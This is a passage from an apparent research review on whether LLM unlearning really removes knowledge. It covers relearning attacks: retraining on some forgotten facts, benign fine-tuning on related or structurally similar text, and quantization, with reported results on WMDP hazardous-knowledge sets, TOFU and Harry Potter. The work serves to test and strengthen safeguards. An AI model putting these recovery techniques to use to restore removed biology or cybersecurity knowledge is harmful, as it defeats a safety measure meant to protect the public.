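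These findings matter more for judging whether an attacker gets usable information than for judging whether the knowledge was removed, since a model can draw on information in its weights and still explain its choice badly.

### Knowledge learned in pretraining

When a model learned something in pretraining, there is rarely a version that was never exposed to it. Developers who filter a subject out of the pretraining text produce one, but most unlearning experiments start from a published model trained on everything. Training a second model can be too expensive even for image generators. Mandal and Gottwald did not run the comparison for their largest model because they could not afford to train another from scratch. Using invented facts solves the problem but makes the test less realistic.

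Deeb and Roger offer an alternative by requiring the facts to be independent and hard to guess, which makes the score of a never-exposed model predictable. On four-choice questions, such a model would score about 25 per cent on V however long it trained on T, so chance is a fair baseline.

Plausible wrong options make a question hard to guess. In Deeb and Roger's question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough sense of the period does not help. T and V are not independent when knowledge leaks between them, most simply through repeated questions. WMDP contains two nearly identical questions about what "Grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant, and a model that trains on one can answer the other without having known the answer beforehand.

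The direct test for leakage is to run the attack on a model that knows neither T nor V and check that its accuracy on V does not rise. No such model is available for pretrained facts, so Deeb and Roger looked for overlap in the questions. They converted WMDP's questions and answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and discarded items whose similarity to another exceeded 0.7 in cybersecurity or 0.6 in biology. They then read pairs just under the threshold to check that these were about different facts. For MMLU, they sorted its 58 subjects into ten broad categories and drew T and V from different categories.

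Small flaws in the data can reverse a finding. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's dataset of invented birthdays, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different dates, and their attack recovered the forgotten information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information after unlearning with gradient difference or training on random incorrect answers.

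Using chance in place of an unknown never-exposed score causes a larger error when less knowledge has been recovered. In the illustrative example above, replacing 31 with 25 raises the share of the gap recovered from 83 to 85 per cent, which hardly matters. For the perfectly unlearned model, it raises the share from zero to 9 per cent. Using chance is therefore safe enough for showing that a method failed, but riskier for showing that a small amount of knowledge remains.

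### Equal starting accuracy

Researchers who lack a never-exposed model often compare unlearning methods with each other, and many rank them by the gain in accuracy under attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out that gains are hard to interpret when the methods start from different accuracies. In its results on questions about the years of twentieth-century events, the attack raised the accuracy of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 46.1 to 64.0 per cent. It raised the accuracy of a second model, unlearned by gradient ascent with an added technique meant to make the result more stable, from 25.8 to 63.7 per cent. The second gain is about twice the first, although the attacker ends up with almost the same accuracy.

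Ranking methods by how much accuracy they regain can put them in the wrong order. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, one modified form of RMU rose from 31.7 to 43.3 per cent, a gain of about 12 points, while a rival method rose from 20.2 to 37.2, a gain of 17. The RMU variant leaves the attacker with six points more accuracy, although its smaller gain makes it look more robust. The rival started below chance, so almost five points of its gain only returned it to chance.

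The paper addresses this by saving the model after every pass through the unlearning data, attacking each saved copy, and comparing copies with nearly the same forget accuracy and similar performance on ordinary text. It does this for one method with and without the extra step it proposes. On cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy from 23.9 to 32.6 per cent with the step and from 23.6 to 38.9 per cent without it. On biology, accuracy rose from 22.8 to 25.4 per cent with the step and from 23.2 to 29.6 per cent without it. The step still helped, but its advantage on cybersecurity fell from 11 points when the starting accuracies differed to under 7 when they nearly matched.

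## Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger apply their definition of removal to real models with a fine-tuning attack called Retraining on T (RTT). An attacker trains the unlearned model on some of the facts the developer tried to remove, and the experimenter checks whether the model can again answer questions about the others. Several later papers have used the procedure, the datasets or both.

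### The procedure

A full run has six steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model already knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Rewrite every fact as plain text and apply the unlearning method to all of them, with a retain set alongside.
3. Divide the facts into five equal parts. Four of them form T and the fifth forms V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, this time as multiple-choice questions with the right answers supplied.
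5. Test the model on the questions in V after every pass through T and keep the highest accuracy.
6. Attack the original model in the same way and divide the first score by the second, which gives the recovery rate.

The format changes between steps 2 and 4 because unlearning on the quiz format might only teach the model to fail quizzes. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns each four-choice question into three plain sentences that state the answer, and the unlearning method uses only these. On the WMDP questions, however, gradient difference worked best when the unlearning data, the attack and the test were all multiple-choice and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was related to the tested facts but did not necessarily contain them. Deeb and Roger chose plain text because it gave the best balance across methods.

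They also compared several losses for the attack, training the model on the letter of the right option, on the letter and the answer, on the whole question with both, or on plain sentences. Training on the whole question recovered the most, so they used it throughout.

Each part contains 157 questions, so T has 628. An attacker can't know beforehand which learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) will work, so Deeb and Roger try six, doubling from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and make six passes through T with each. They repeat the run with a different part as V and average the two results. The 5.5-point margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/314), where 314 is the number of test questions in the two runs.

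Keeping the best of 36 readings makes sense in a test meant to find the strongest attack, but it slightly inflates the score of a model that is only guessing. Such a model's accuracy on 157 four-choice questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the highest of several scores will usually be above 25 per cent.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger wanted facts that were independent, that the model knew without extra training, and that resembled what developers would want to remove. None of their four datasets is ideal on all three counts.

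| Dataset | Facts to forget | Retain set | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Educational web pages | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Exam questions from five other groups | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions, with overlapping ones removed | Educational web pages | Pretraining |
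| Random Birthdays | Invented names and randomly chosen birth years | Some MMLU groups | Fine-tuning by the experimenters |

WMDP-Deduped is closest to the hazardous knowledge that motivates much of this work. T and V are least related in the MMLU set. As an example of independent facts, Deeb and Roger give the resistance of a coil in a wattmeter, which measures electrical power, and whether Bill Clinton was a "transformational" leader. Training on the first is very unlikely to teach a model the second.

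Random Birthdays is the safest choice for keeping the facts independent, since nobody can infer one random year from another. But the original model doesn't know these years, so the experimenters first have to fine-tune it on them.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers mainly to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference and RMU sharply reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions, while wrong-answer training reduced it less. After RTT, accuracy on all three pretrained datasets returned close to its original level. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that lowered retain accuracy by 5 per cent or less.

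One possible explanation is that the retain term limited the unlearning, since it favours small changes to the weights. To test this, the experimenters varied the strength of the retain term in RMU on the Years dataset, from a coefficient of 1,000 down to zero. At one of the strongest unlearning settings, retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing, yet RTT still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years. RTT also often worked when the unlearning loss had no retain term. The methods could therefore severely damage a model's general ability and still leave most of the forgotten dates in its weights.

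The result does not depend on how Deeb and Roger implemented RMU, because RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in an unlearned Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP researchers made and published. A wider search over learning rates also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult.

### The correction to the birthdays result

The first version of the paper reported recovery on Random Birthdays too, but that dataset still contained the accidental duplicate names. Deeb and Roger published corrected results in a February 2025 revision. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and wrong-answer training but stayed high for RMU. Their note on the change does not explain how a few repeated names had allowed the attack to succeed.

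A recovery rate below 35 per cent is close to complete removal. The original model answers nearly every birthday question correctly, so this rate means an accuracy of roughly 35 per cent or less, compared with 31.2 per cent for the never-exposed model. This gap is within the margin of error, so RTT did not show a clear difference between the models unlearned by these two methods and the never-exposed one.

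### Why facts added by fine-tuning are a weak testbed

In the corrected result, gradient difference removed most of what fine-tuning had recently taught the model but almost none of what it had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They conclude that evaluations using fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works, and recommend testing on pretrained knowledge.

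*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, offers a fuller explanation. Synthetic facts added by fine-tuning tend to be separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, and many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, so they can undo the addition fairly directly. Knowledge from pretraining may be tied to much else that the model needs. A model learns an invented person's birthday from a few similar sentences in one short burst of training. It learns the year Juan Carlos became king over a far longer process, probably from many different texts that also teach it about Spain, monarchy and the 1970s. Raising the loss on three sentences about the date reverses only a small part of that training.

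*PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of model, points out that TOFU and MUSE test only the unlearning of knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, although developers may need to remove knowledge acquired in pretraining. It therefore also tests the unlearning of facts about celebrities that the model learned well in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset and left the general question open. Later results are mixed. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran RTT on Random Birthdays with two models. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 99.3 per cent before unlearning, 23.5 per cent after gradient ascent and 87.2 per cent after RTT. Gradient difference and wrong-answer training had left it above 60 per cent before RTT, so its final scores of 80.2 and 73.8 per cent are weak evidence of recovery. Zephyr-7B started at 96.1 per cent and regained less,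 scoring no higher than 55.4 per cent after RTT with any method tested.

Facts taught by fine-tuning are therefore not always easy to remove. Pretrained facts matter more and are probably harder to remove, so a method that fails on fine-tuned facts will probably fail on pretrained ones too, and a method that succeeds still has to be tested on them.

### Testing the test

To check that RTT can recover well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger used the model that had learned random birthdays in the first half of its layers and unlearned some of them in the second half. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 per cent to 35 per cent. Because they froze the first half during unlearning, the weights that stored the birthdays did not change, so the information must still have been there.

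After RTT, the model scored 83 per cent, which is below the original 98 but about equal to its score on the birthdays it was supposed to keep. The attack therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything that remained accessible. Hiding the facts had taken an extensive search for suitable settings and many attempts even after the search, but recovering them did not take repeated attempts.

The experiment also makes the corrected birthdays result more convincing. On the same kind of facts, RTT recovered the hidden answers when gradient difference could change only the upper layers, but recovered little when it could change the whole network. One would expect this difference if unlearning across the whole network really removed the facts. It isn't proof, because such unlearning could also hide facts in a way that the frozen-layer model doesn't imitate.

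### What RTT can miss

RTT may still miss knowledge when a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* describes a method that deliberately comes close to this. It splits the forget set into groups and unlearns them in sequence, while training the model to keep the groups it hasn't yet unlearned. The aim is to block each group separately, so that removing one block leaves others in place.

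The experimenters divided WMDP into four groups, trained a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with the layered method on the second and third, and tested it on the first. Training on multiple-choice questions left accuracy at 30 per cent, close to chance, so an evaluator who used only the standard RTT might have concluded that the model had lost nearly all its knowledge of the first group. Training on ordinary text about the same two groups raised accuracy to 53 per cent, the same score that the text attack reached on a model unlearned with plain RMU. The layered method had blocked the multiple-choice attack without removing the knowledge.

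The text attack was also stronger on models unlearned with RMU alone. With MMLU split into three groups, training on one group as multiple-choice questions brought accuracy on the others to between 49 and 53 per cent, while training on the corresponding text brought it to between 62 and 66. Deeb and Roger found the reverse when they compared attack formats, and the format made less difference on WMDP for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, so a careful attacker would try both. Ordinary text can also contain more facts than the question it accompanies, so some of the extra recovery could be new learning. Running the same training on a model that had never been exposed to the facts would show how much.

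The order of the groups also matters. In a three-group version of the layered RMU experiment, multiple-choice training on the second group raised accuracy on the third to 50 per cent but on the first only to 31. The choice of facts for T can therefore change how well a method appears to work, and a single random split may be misleading. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* addresses this by attacking with every combination of groups, though it uses one learning rate, whereas Deeb and Roger tried six.

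### Later tests on newer methods and models

Later papers have used disjoint splits more consistently against RMU than against any other method. Guo and colleagues and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* both used the original paper's proportions, training on 80 per cent of the facts and testing the other 20. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Paper | Model | Facts | Original model | After RMU | After RTT |
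|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Years | 63.2 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Years | 56.3 | 20.9 | 59.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Deduped | 59.2 | 24.8 | 56.7 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Llama 3.1 8B | Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
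| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |

The original scores in the table were measured before any attack, so dividing by them doesn't give a true recovery rate. On Years, two of the attacked models scored above the original, presumably because training on T also improves how a model handles the questions. Recovery was weakest on biology, but that RMU run had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent, so general damage may account for some of the difference.

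Guo and colleagues also tested NPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on Years fell to 26.5 per cent after unlearning with NPO and returned to 67.7 after RTT. On MMLU, RTT raised accuracy only from 31.2 to 38.8 per cent, but this does not show resistance to recovery, because the unlearned model had stopped working as a language model. In separate tests of general ability, it scored zero on both reasoning and factual questions, and its fluency score was 42.5, when most of the other unlearned models scored around 700.

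Their own method did much better. It finds the blocks of layers that react most strongly to the forget set, puts them back in the original model and repeats the unlearning on them there. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy after RTT was 36.0 per cent on Years, 38.8 on WMDP-Deduped and 28.0 on MMLU, with general ability largely intact. But the results depend heavily on the settings. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of blocks and the share they treated, accuracy on Years after RTT ranged from 15.2 to 50.0 per cent.

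Two related papers have reduced recovery further. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) stops unlearning once the model's loss on ordinary encyclopedia text passes a set limit, then attacks the model with 100 passes through the training facts instead of six. It reports about 30 times the robustness of earlier methods with only 0.1 per cent disruption allowed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combined CIR with its own method, minor-component unlearning, and reached 26.4 to 31.6 per cent after RTT on the three sets of facts in the table, while lowering MMLU by about one point or less. The added component also reduced the rebound on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The scores after RTT are near chance and come from pretrained facts, which makes them the clearest exceptions so far to the original finding. They also come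 from the teams that designed the methods, so independent attacks on the same models would be more informative than another table of the same kind.

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also retrains models on some forgotten facts and tests them on the others, but it uses facts about celebrities that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B had learned in pretraining. Each of six existing unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to zero. After retraining on 10 or 30 per cent of these facts, the models answered between 18 and 76 per cent of the others correctly, with the highest figure coming from Llama after unlearning with RMU.

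The lower figures in that range are weak evidence. Yang and colleagues set 33 per cent as the forget accuracy at which unlearning should stop, about what random choice among three options would give. A model that scores zero is well below chance, and an attack that merely stopped it from avoiding the right answer would raise its score to about a third. That can't explain a jump to 76 per cent. Several of the percentages also match simple fractions such as 13/19, which suggests the test sets were small.

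*Unlearning That Lasts* found much less recovery with its own method after retraining the model on two of five forgotten topics and testing it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The score was still rising slowly, so a longer attack might recover more.

*RepSelect* (2026) splits its filtered WMDP questions in half, so the attacker trains on rewritten versions of about 94 biology questions and the test uses the other 95. *RepSelect* also measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, whereas RTT normally counts right and wrong choices. This probability can rise when knowledge has partly returned, even if the model still chooses the same option. But an attacker with 94 facts has far less to work with than one with 628, so a low score here is weaker evidence of removal.

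There is less evidence from larger models. The models in the table and in Yang and colleagues' experiments have between three and eight billion weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applied RMU to Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many weights as the largest of these, and the model scored 83.0 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, against 81.5 before unlearning. At those settings RMU had not suppressed the knowledge, so there was nothing for an attack to recover.

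## Recovery through training on related or harmless text

Retraining on T requires an attacker who already has some of the forgotten facts and wants the rest. In benign relearning, forgotten knowledge can return after someone trains the unlearned model on text that contains none of the tested answers. The text may be related or unrelated to the forgotten subject, and the person may or may not be trying to recover the answers.

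Related text may contain hints that let a model work out an answer, so comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on the removed knowledge matters more here than with independent facts.

### Missing titles and names

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assume that the attacker has access to the unlearned model, either as weights or through a fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They tried fine-tuning on parts of the forget set that omit the tested answers and on public information about the same subject.

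They first used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained the unlearned model on question-and-answer pairs about one book by each author and asked it for the author's other books. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the training text mentioned *Promise by the Seine*, and the title being tested was *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 relearning steps it gave the right title, but after 48 it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", which resembles the title in its new training text.

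To check that the training text did not give the titles away, the researchers trained an ordinary Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU, on the same pairs. It produced none of the missing titles after 30, 48 or 60 steps, while the unlearned model's success rates were 40, 30 and 20 per cent. These rates are coarse because the test covers only ten authors. But the titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights, since the ordinary model produced none.

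In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, quizzes and fan discussions, then unlearned this material with Eldan and Russinovich's method of substitute answers. For the relearning text, they took one novel and cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 relearning steps, it answered "Hermione Granger".

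In both tests, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when unlearning had been brief, and less often as the number of unlearning steps grew. More unlearning may have removed more of the knowledge, or it may have damaged the models too badly for a short attack to repair. Longer attacks did not always help. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 relearning steps, regardless of how long unlearning had lasted. The Harry Potter model correctly named Hermione after 400 steps but incorrectly named Dolores Umbridge after 1,600.

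### Public information

An attacker may have no part of the forget set, so the researchers also tried text that anyone could find or write. They fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B chat model to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. GPT-4 wrote these facts, which contained no text from the excerpt. The researchers gave the model the first half of each of 15 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the originals. The match improved significantly after training on the facts, especially for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

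For WMDP, the researchers picked 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer. GPT-4 wrote general background for relearning on the terms in each question, and a second pass removed any passage that gave away an answer. The researchers then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. One model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before relearning and 6.2 afterwards. In another set of runs that used LoRA for unlearning, the original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

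These scores are weaker evidence than the TOFU result because there is no model that never saw the material to compare them with. The grader judged answer quality, so part of the rise may come from repaired general ability. With RMU, relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers but not written completions, and it worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had changed.

### How one name can bring back another

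The usual forgetting losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it. They do not target the association between one part of a passage and another. If further training makes the first part likely again, the second may become likely too.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* tests this idea with lists of common first names. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorize the lists, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a chosen number of times. They had the model unlearn a set of lists of male names until it never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off immediately after "Anthony", with no "Mark" in the text. Finally, they gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony". The table gives the percentage of its continuations that contained the pair.

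| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once in the original training | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

The training optimized only the model's loss on "Anthony", but its loss on "Mark" fell too. A pair that the model had seen only once did not return at all. If this explanation is right, benign relearning should mainly recover things the model has often seen together, such as the names of characters from one novel.

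The researchers also varied the new training text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair every time, while English female names did so 20 per cent of the time and gibberish 9 per cent. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also brought it back only 9 per cent of the time, so the right name was not enough when the surrounding text looked different.

Strong associations between words can't explain all of the recovery. In RTT, the tested facts are independent of those in the training text but still return, so something other than the subject must connect the two sets of facts.

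### Image classifiers that train only on permitted data

In language models, it is hard to separate forbidden knowledge from permitted knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) by using image classifiers small enough that they could also train a never-exposed model. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then unlearned 500 pictures of airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes, which a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The never-exposed model already recognizes nearly all typical airplanes, so testing with those would be useless.

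After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to about 50 per cent, close to the never-exposed model's score. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for several unlearning methods, including one that assigned random labels to the forgotten pictures and SCRUB, which alternates between matching the original model's predictions on the retain set and moving away from them on the forget set. The never-exposed model stayed at about 50 per cent after the same training, so seeing the 4,500 other airplanes in the retain set does not teach a model to recognize the atypical ones.

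A common privacy test, which tries to distinguish pictures used in training from new ones, did not detect the problem. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The test scored 51.6 per cent on the SCRUB model and 52.2 per cent on the never-exposed model, so by this measure SCRUB had worked.

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never seen. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures recovered less, which suggests that retraining on old examples is particularly effective. The effect was also smaller on a set of higher-resolution photographs, where the SCRUB model's accuracy rose from 85.7 to 93.4 per cent, while that of the model never exposed to the forgotten pictures fell from 67.5 to 63.5. Methods that moved the weights further from the original model generally resisted recovery better, so the researchers designed a penalty for staying close to it.

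Even without an attacker, a developer who unlearns some data and then continues training on the rest, as part of an ordinary update, could undo the unlearning without noticing. However, this experiment used image classifiers with about 11 to 21 million weights and pictures chosen because they are hard to recognize.

### Graded relevance in the BLUR benchmark

If related text can revive forgotten knowledge, more closely related text should work better. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR partly to measure this. It supplies relearning texts at three levels of relevance for each of three forgotten subjects:

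- **Harry Potter:** paragraphs about the character, text about wizards and magic, or filler.
- **WMDP:** the background text from the earlier experiment, general college biology, or filler.
- **Famous people**, from a benchmark called RWKU: text about films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten people, text about popular car brands, or filler.

The filler is always 20 paragraphs of *Lorem Ipsum*, the mock Latin placeholder text. BLUR scores an answer by the share of the original model's answer that it reproduces, counting the longest sequence of words the two have in common. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the answer reproduces the whole original.

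| Forgotten subject | Unlearning method | Before relearning | High relevance | Middle relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
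| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery seems to increase with the relevance of the training text to the removed knowledge. Their Harry Potter and WMDP results support this, but their results on famous people do not fit well. Training on text about car brands restored as much knowledge as training on text about celebrities, though car brands have no obvious connection to the people the model had forgotten.

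The most relevant Harry Potter text also isn't entirely harmless, because it gives Harry's date of birth and one of BLUR's test questions asks for his birthday. Some of that score may therefore come from the model learning answers during the attack.

### Shared wording

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the conclusion about relevance. BLUR trains the model once through each text, so longer texts give it more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single test at the end can miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps, tested the model after each one and kept the highest score. Most of the relevant texts' advantage disappeared. Moderately relevant texts often came close to highly relevant ones, and on Harry Potter even the mock Latin did about as well as both. Keeping the highest score inflates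 the results somewhat, as it does in RTT, but a large effect of relevance should still have been visible.

They then tested a different explanation, that the new text works when its sentences are built like the forgotten ones. They measured the resemblance between two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer sentence)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into the other. Identical sentences score 1.

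The experiment again used ten authors from TOFU, this time with a Llama-2-7B chat model. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One relearning set contained all the other questions about the same authors, such as those about their genre or awards. The other set used the same wording as the target questions to ask for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the same-subject set and 0.45 for the same-wording set.

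The same-wording set restored far more than the same-subject set. In one comparison, it brought back 20 per cent of the names after 11 relearning steps and 80 per cent after 23. The same-subject set brought back none even after 47 steps, although its questions contained the authors' names and sometimes their birthplaces. Neither set recovered any names from a never-exposed model.

The same-wording questions came from the retain set, so the original model had trained on them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that familiar examples revive more removed knowledge than unfamiliar ones, so part of the advantage could come from familiarity. Invented name questions about authors the model had never seen would separate the effect of familiarity from that of wording.

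### Why the wording might matter

TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss on these stock words more than on the names themselves, and that the gap widened as unlearning continued. Gradient ascent can apparently stop the model from answering by making it unable to begin the sentence. Training on other questions with the same wording restores the beginning, and the model can then give the name.

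In a direct test, the unlearned model was given the opening of the answer and had to supply only the name. It named the right author about 90 per cent of the time. The test changed no weights, so the knowledge was plainly still there.

They also rewrote the forgotten questions in varied wording before unlearning, which lowered the average similarity to the same-wording set from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss then rose about equally on stock words and names. Supplying the opening recovered 30 per cent of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later, and the same-wording attack recovered nothing after 50 steps. This supports the explanation, but it's a weaker test of removal because the attack still used TOFU's original phrasing, and an attacker could instead choose text that resembles the rewritten questions.

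The evidence is weaker for knowledge from pretraining. In one test on Harry Potter, training on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised scores much more than training on paragraphs about Harry Potter, even though the paragraphs at least partly answered five of the ten test questions. But the trivia sometimes raised scores above the original model's, which suggests that the model was also learning to answer short questions better. The test didn't include a model that had never been exposed to Harry Potter, which could have shown how much this contributed.

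In an experiment on a passage from WMDP's forget set, Yoon and colleagues replaced the key terms with unrelated words, producing nonsense with the same sentence structure. Training on this nonsense for about 24 steps almost fully restored the model's answers to questions about the passage. Training on nonsense questions in the style of the test questions did much less. In this experiment, then, similarity to the unlearned text mattered more for recovery than similarity to the test's format. However, the altered passage still named the enzyme that the original was about, so it shared some of the subject as well as the sentence structure.

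### Whether the findings conflict

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. BLUR compares texts that differ in subject, length and style at once, while the TOFU experiment separates subject from wording. Yoon and colleagues argue that wording can also account for the ranking in BLUR, in which subject and wording both vary, because the more relevant texts usually resemble the forgotten material more closely. That argument is weak for Harry Potter, where the three similarity scores (0.189, 0.177 and 0.182) are too close to explain much of the ranking.

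The earlier TOFU result, in which training on questions about one book brought back answers about another, also fits either explanation. The new text and the test both concerned the same author's books, so they probably shared phrasing as well as a subject. The same is true of the Harry Potter novel with Hermione removed. Shared wording is the better-supported cause where the forgotten answers follow a rigid pattern, as in TOFU. It is less certain for facts that a model learned from many differently worded texts, where the experiment with names suggests that frequent association also matters.

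### Customers who fine-tune a model

The two explanations call for different precautions. If recovery depended on a shared subject, the risk would come mainly from customers in related fields, such as a medical publisher that fine-tunes a model from which the developer has removed virology. A provider could then screen training text by topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that this screening would miss text that shares only its form with the forgotten material. Suppose a provider has removed the details of people who asked for deletion, all phrased as answers to "What is the full name of the person born on this date?" A clinic that trains the model on patient records in the same format might bring some of those names back. Rejecting every upload in that format would turn away many legitimate customers.

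The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen by accident. An attacker can test the model after every training step and keep the best version, so the highest score is the right measure of the danger from attackers. A customer stops training when the model does the customer's own task well, which may be before or after the forgotten material resurfaces. BLUR's single pass through each text may be the more realistic test of accidental recovery, though it is a flawed way to compare subjects.

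Yoon and colleagues found that relearning with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, restored forgotten names faster and more completely than training the whole model. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* found that models unlearned with LoRA were easier to attack. These results come from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. A provider that hosts the customer's version can still filter its prompts and answers, and the relearning experiments did not test this defence.

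## Recovery through low-bit quantization and other weight changes

The attacks described so far all use training text of some kind. Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, needs no training text, and people routinely use it to make models smaller and faster. Llama-2-7B's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

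This matters in practice to any company that unlearns data from a model and then publishes the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a paper by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Harvard and Amazon, describes a data owner who has asked for copyrighted text to be deleted. The owner downloads the updated model, quantizes it and finds the text still there, which could expose the company to legal action.

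### How rounding can undo unlearning

The simplest form of quantization takes a group of weights and finds the one furthest from zero. With N bits per weight, it sets a step size Δ and moves every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of Δ:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

The paper works through an example in which the largest weight is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter. At 4 bits the step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0 and every weight between 12.5 and 37.5 becomes 25. At 8 bits the step is 200/128 = 1.5625, so only weights within about 0.78 of zero become 0.

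Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 31. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, 30 rounds to 29.69 and 31 rounds to 31.25, so the change remains and grows slightly.

The claim that a 4-bit model reflects a change only when it exceeds 12.5 is true of a weight that starts at zero, in the middle of its interval. A weight of 12.4 needs to move by only 0.1 to reach the next interval. A more accurate measure is the chance of crossing a boundary, which for evenly spread weights is the size of the change divided by the width of the interval. A weight that moves by 1 has a 4 per cent chance of crossing at 4 bits (1/25) and a 64 per cent chance at 8 bits (1/1.5625).

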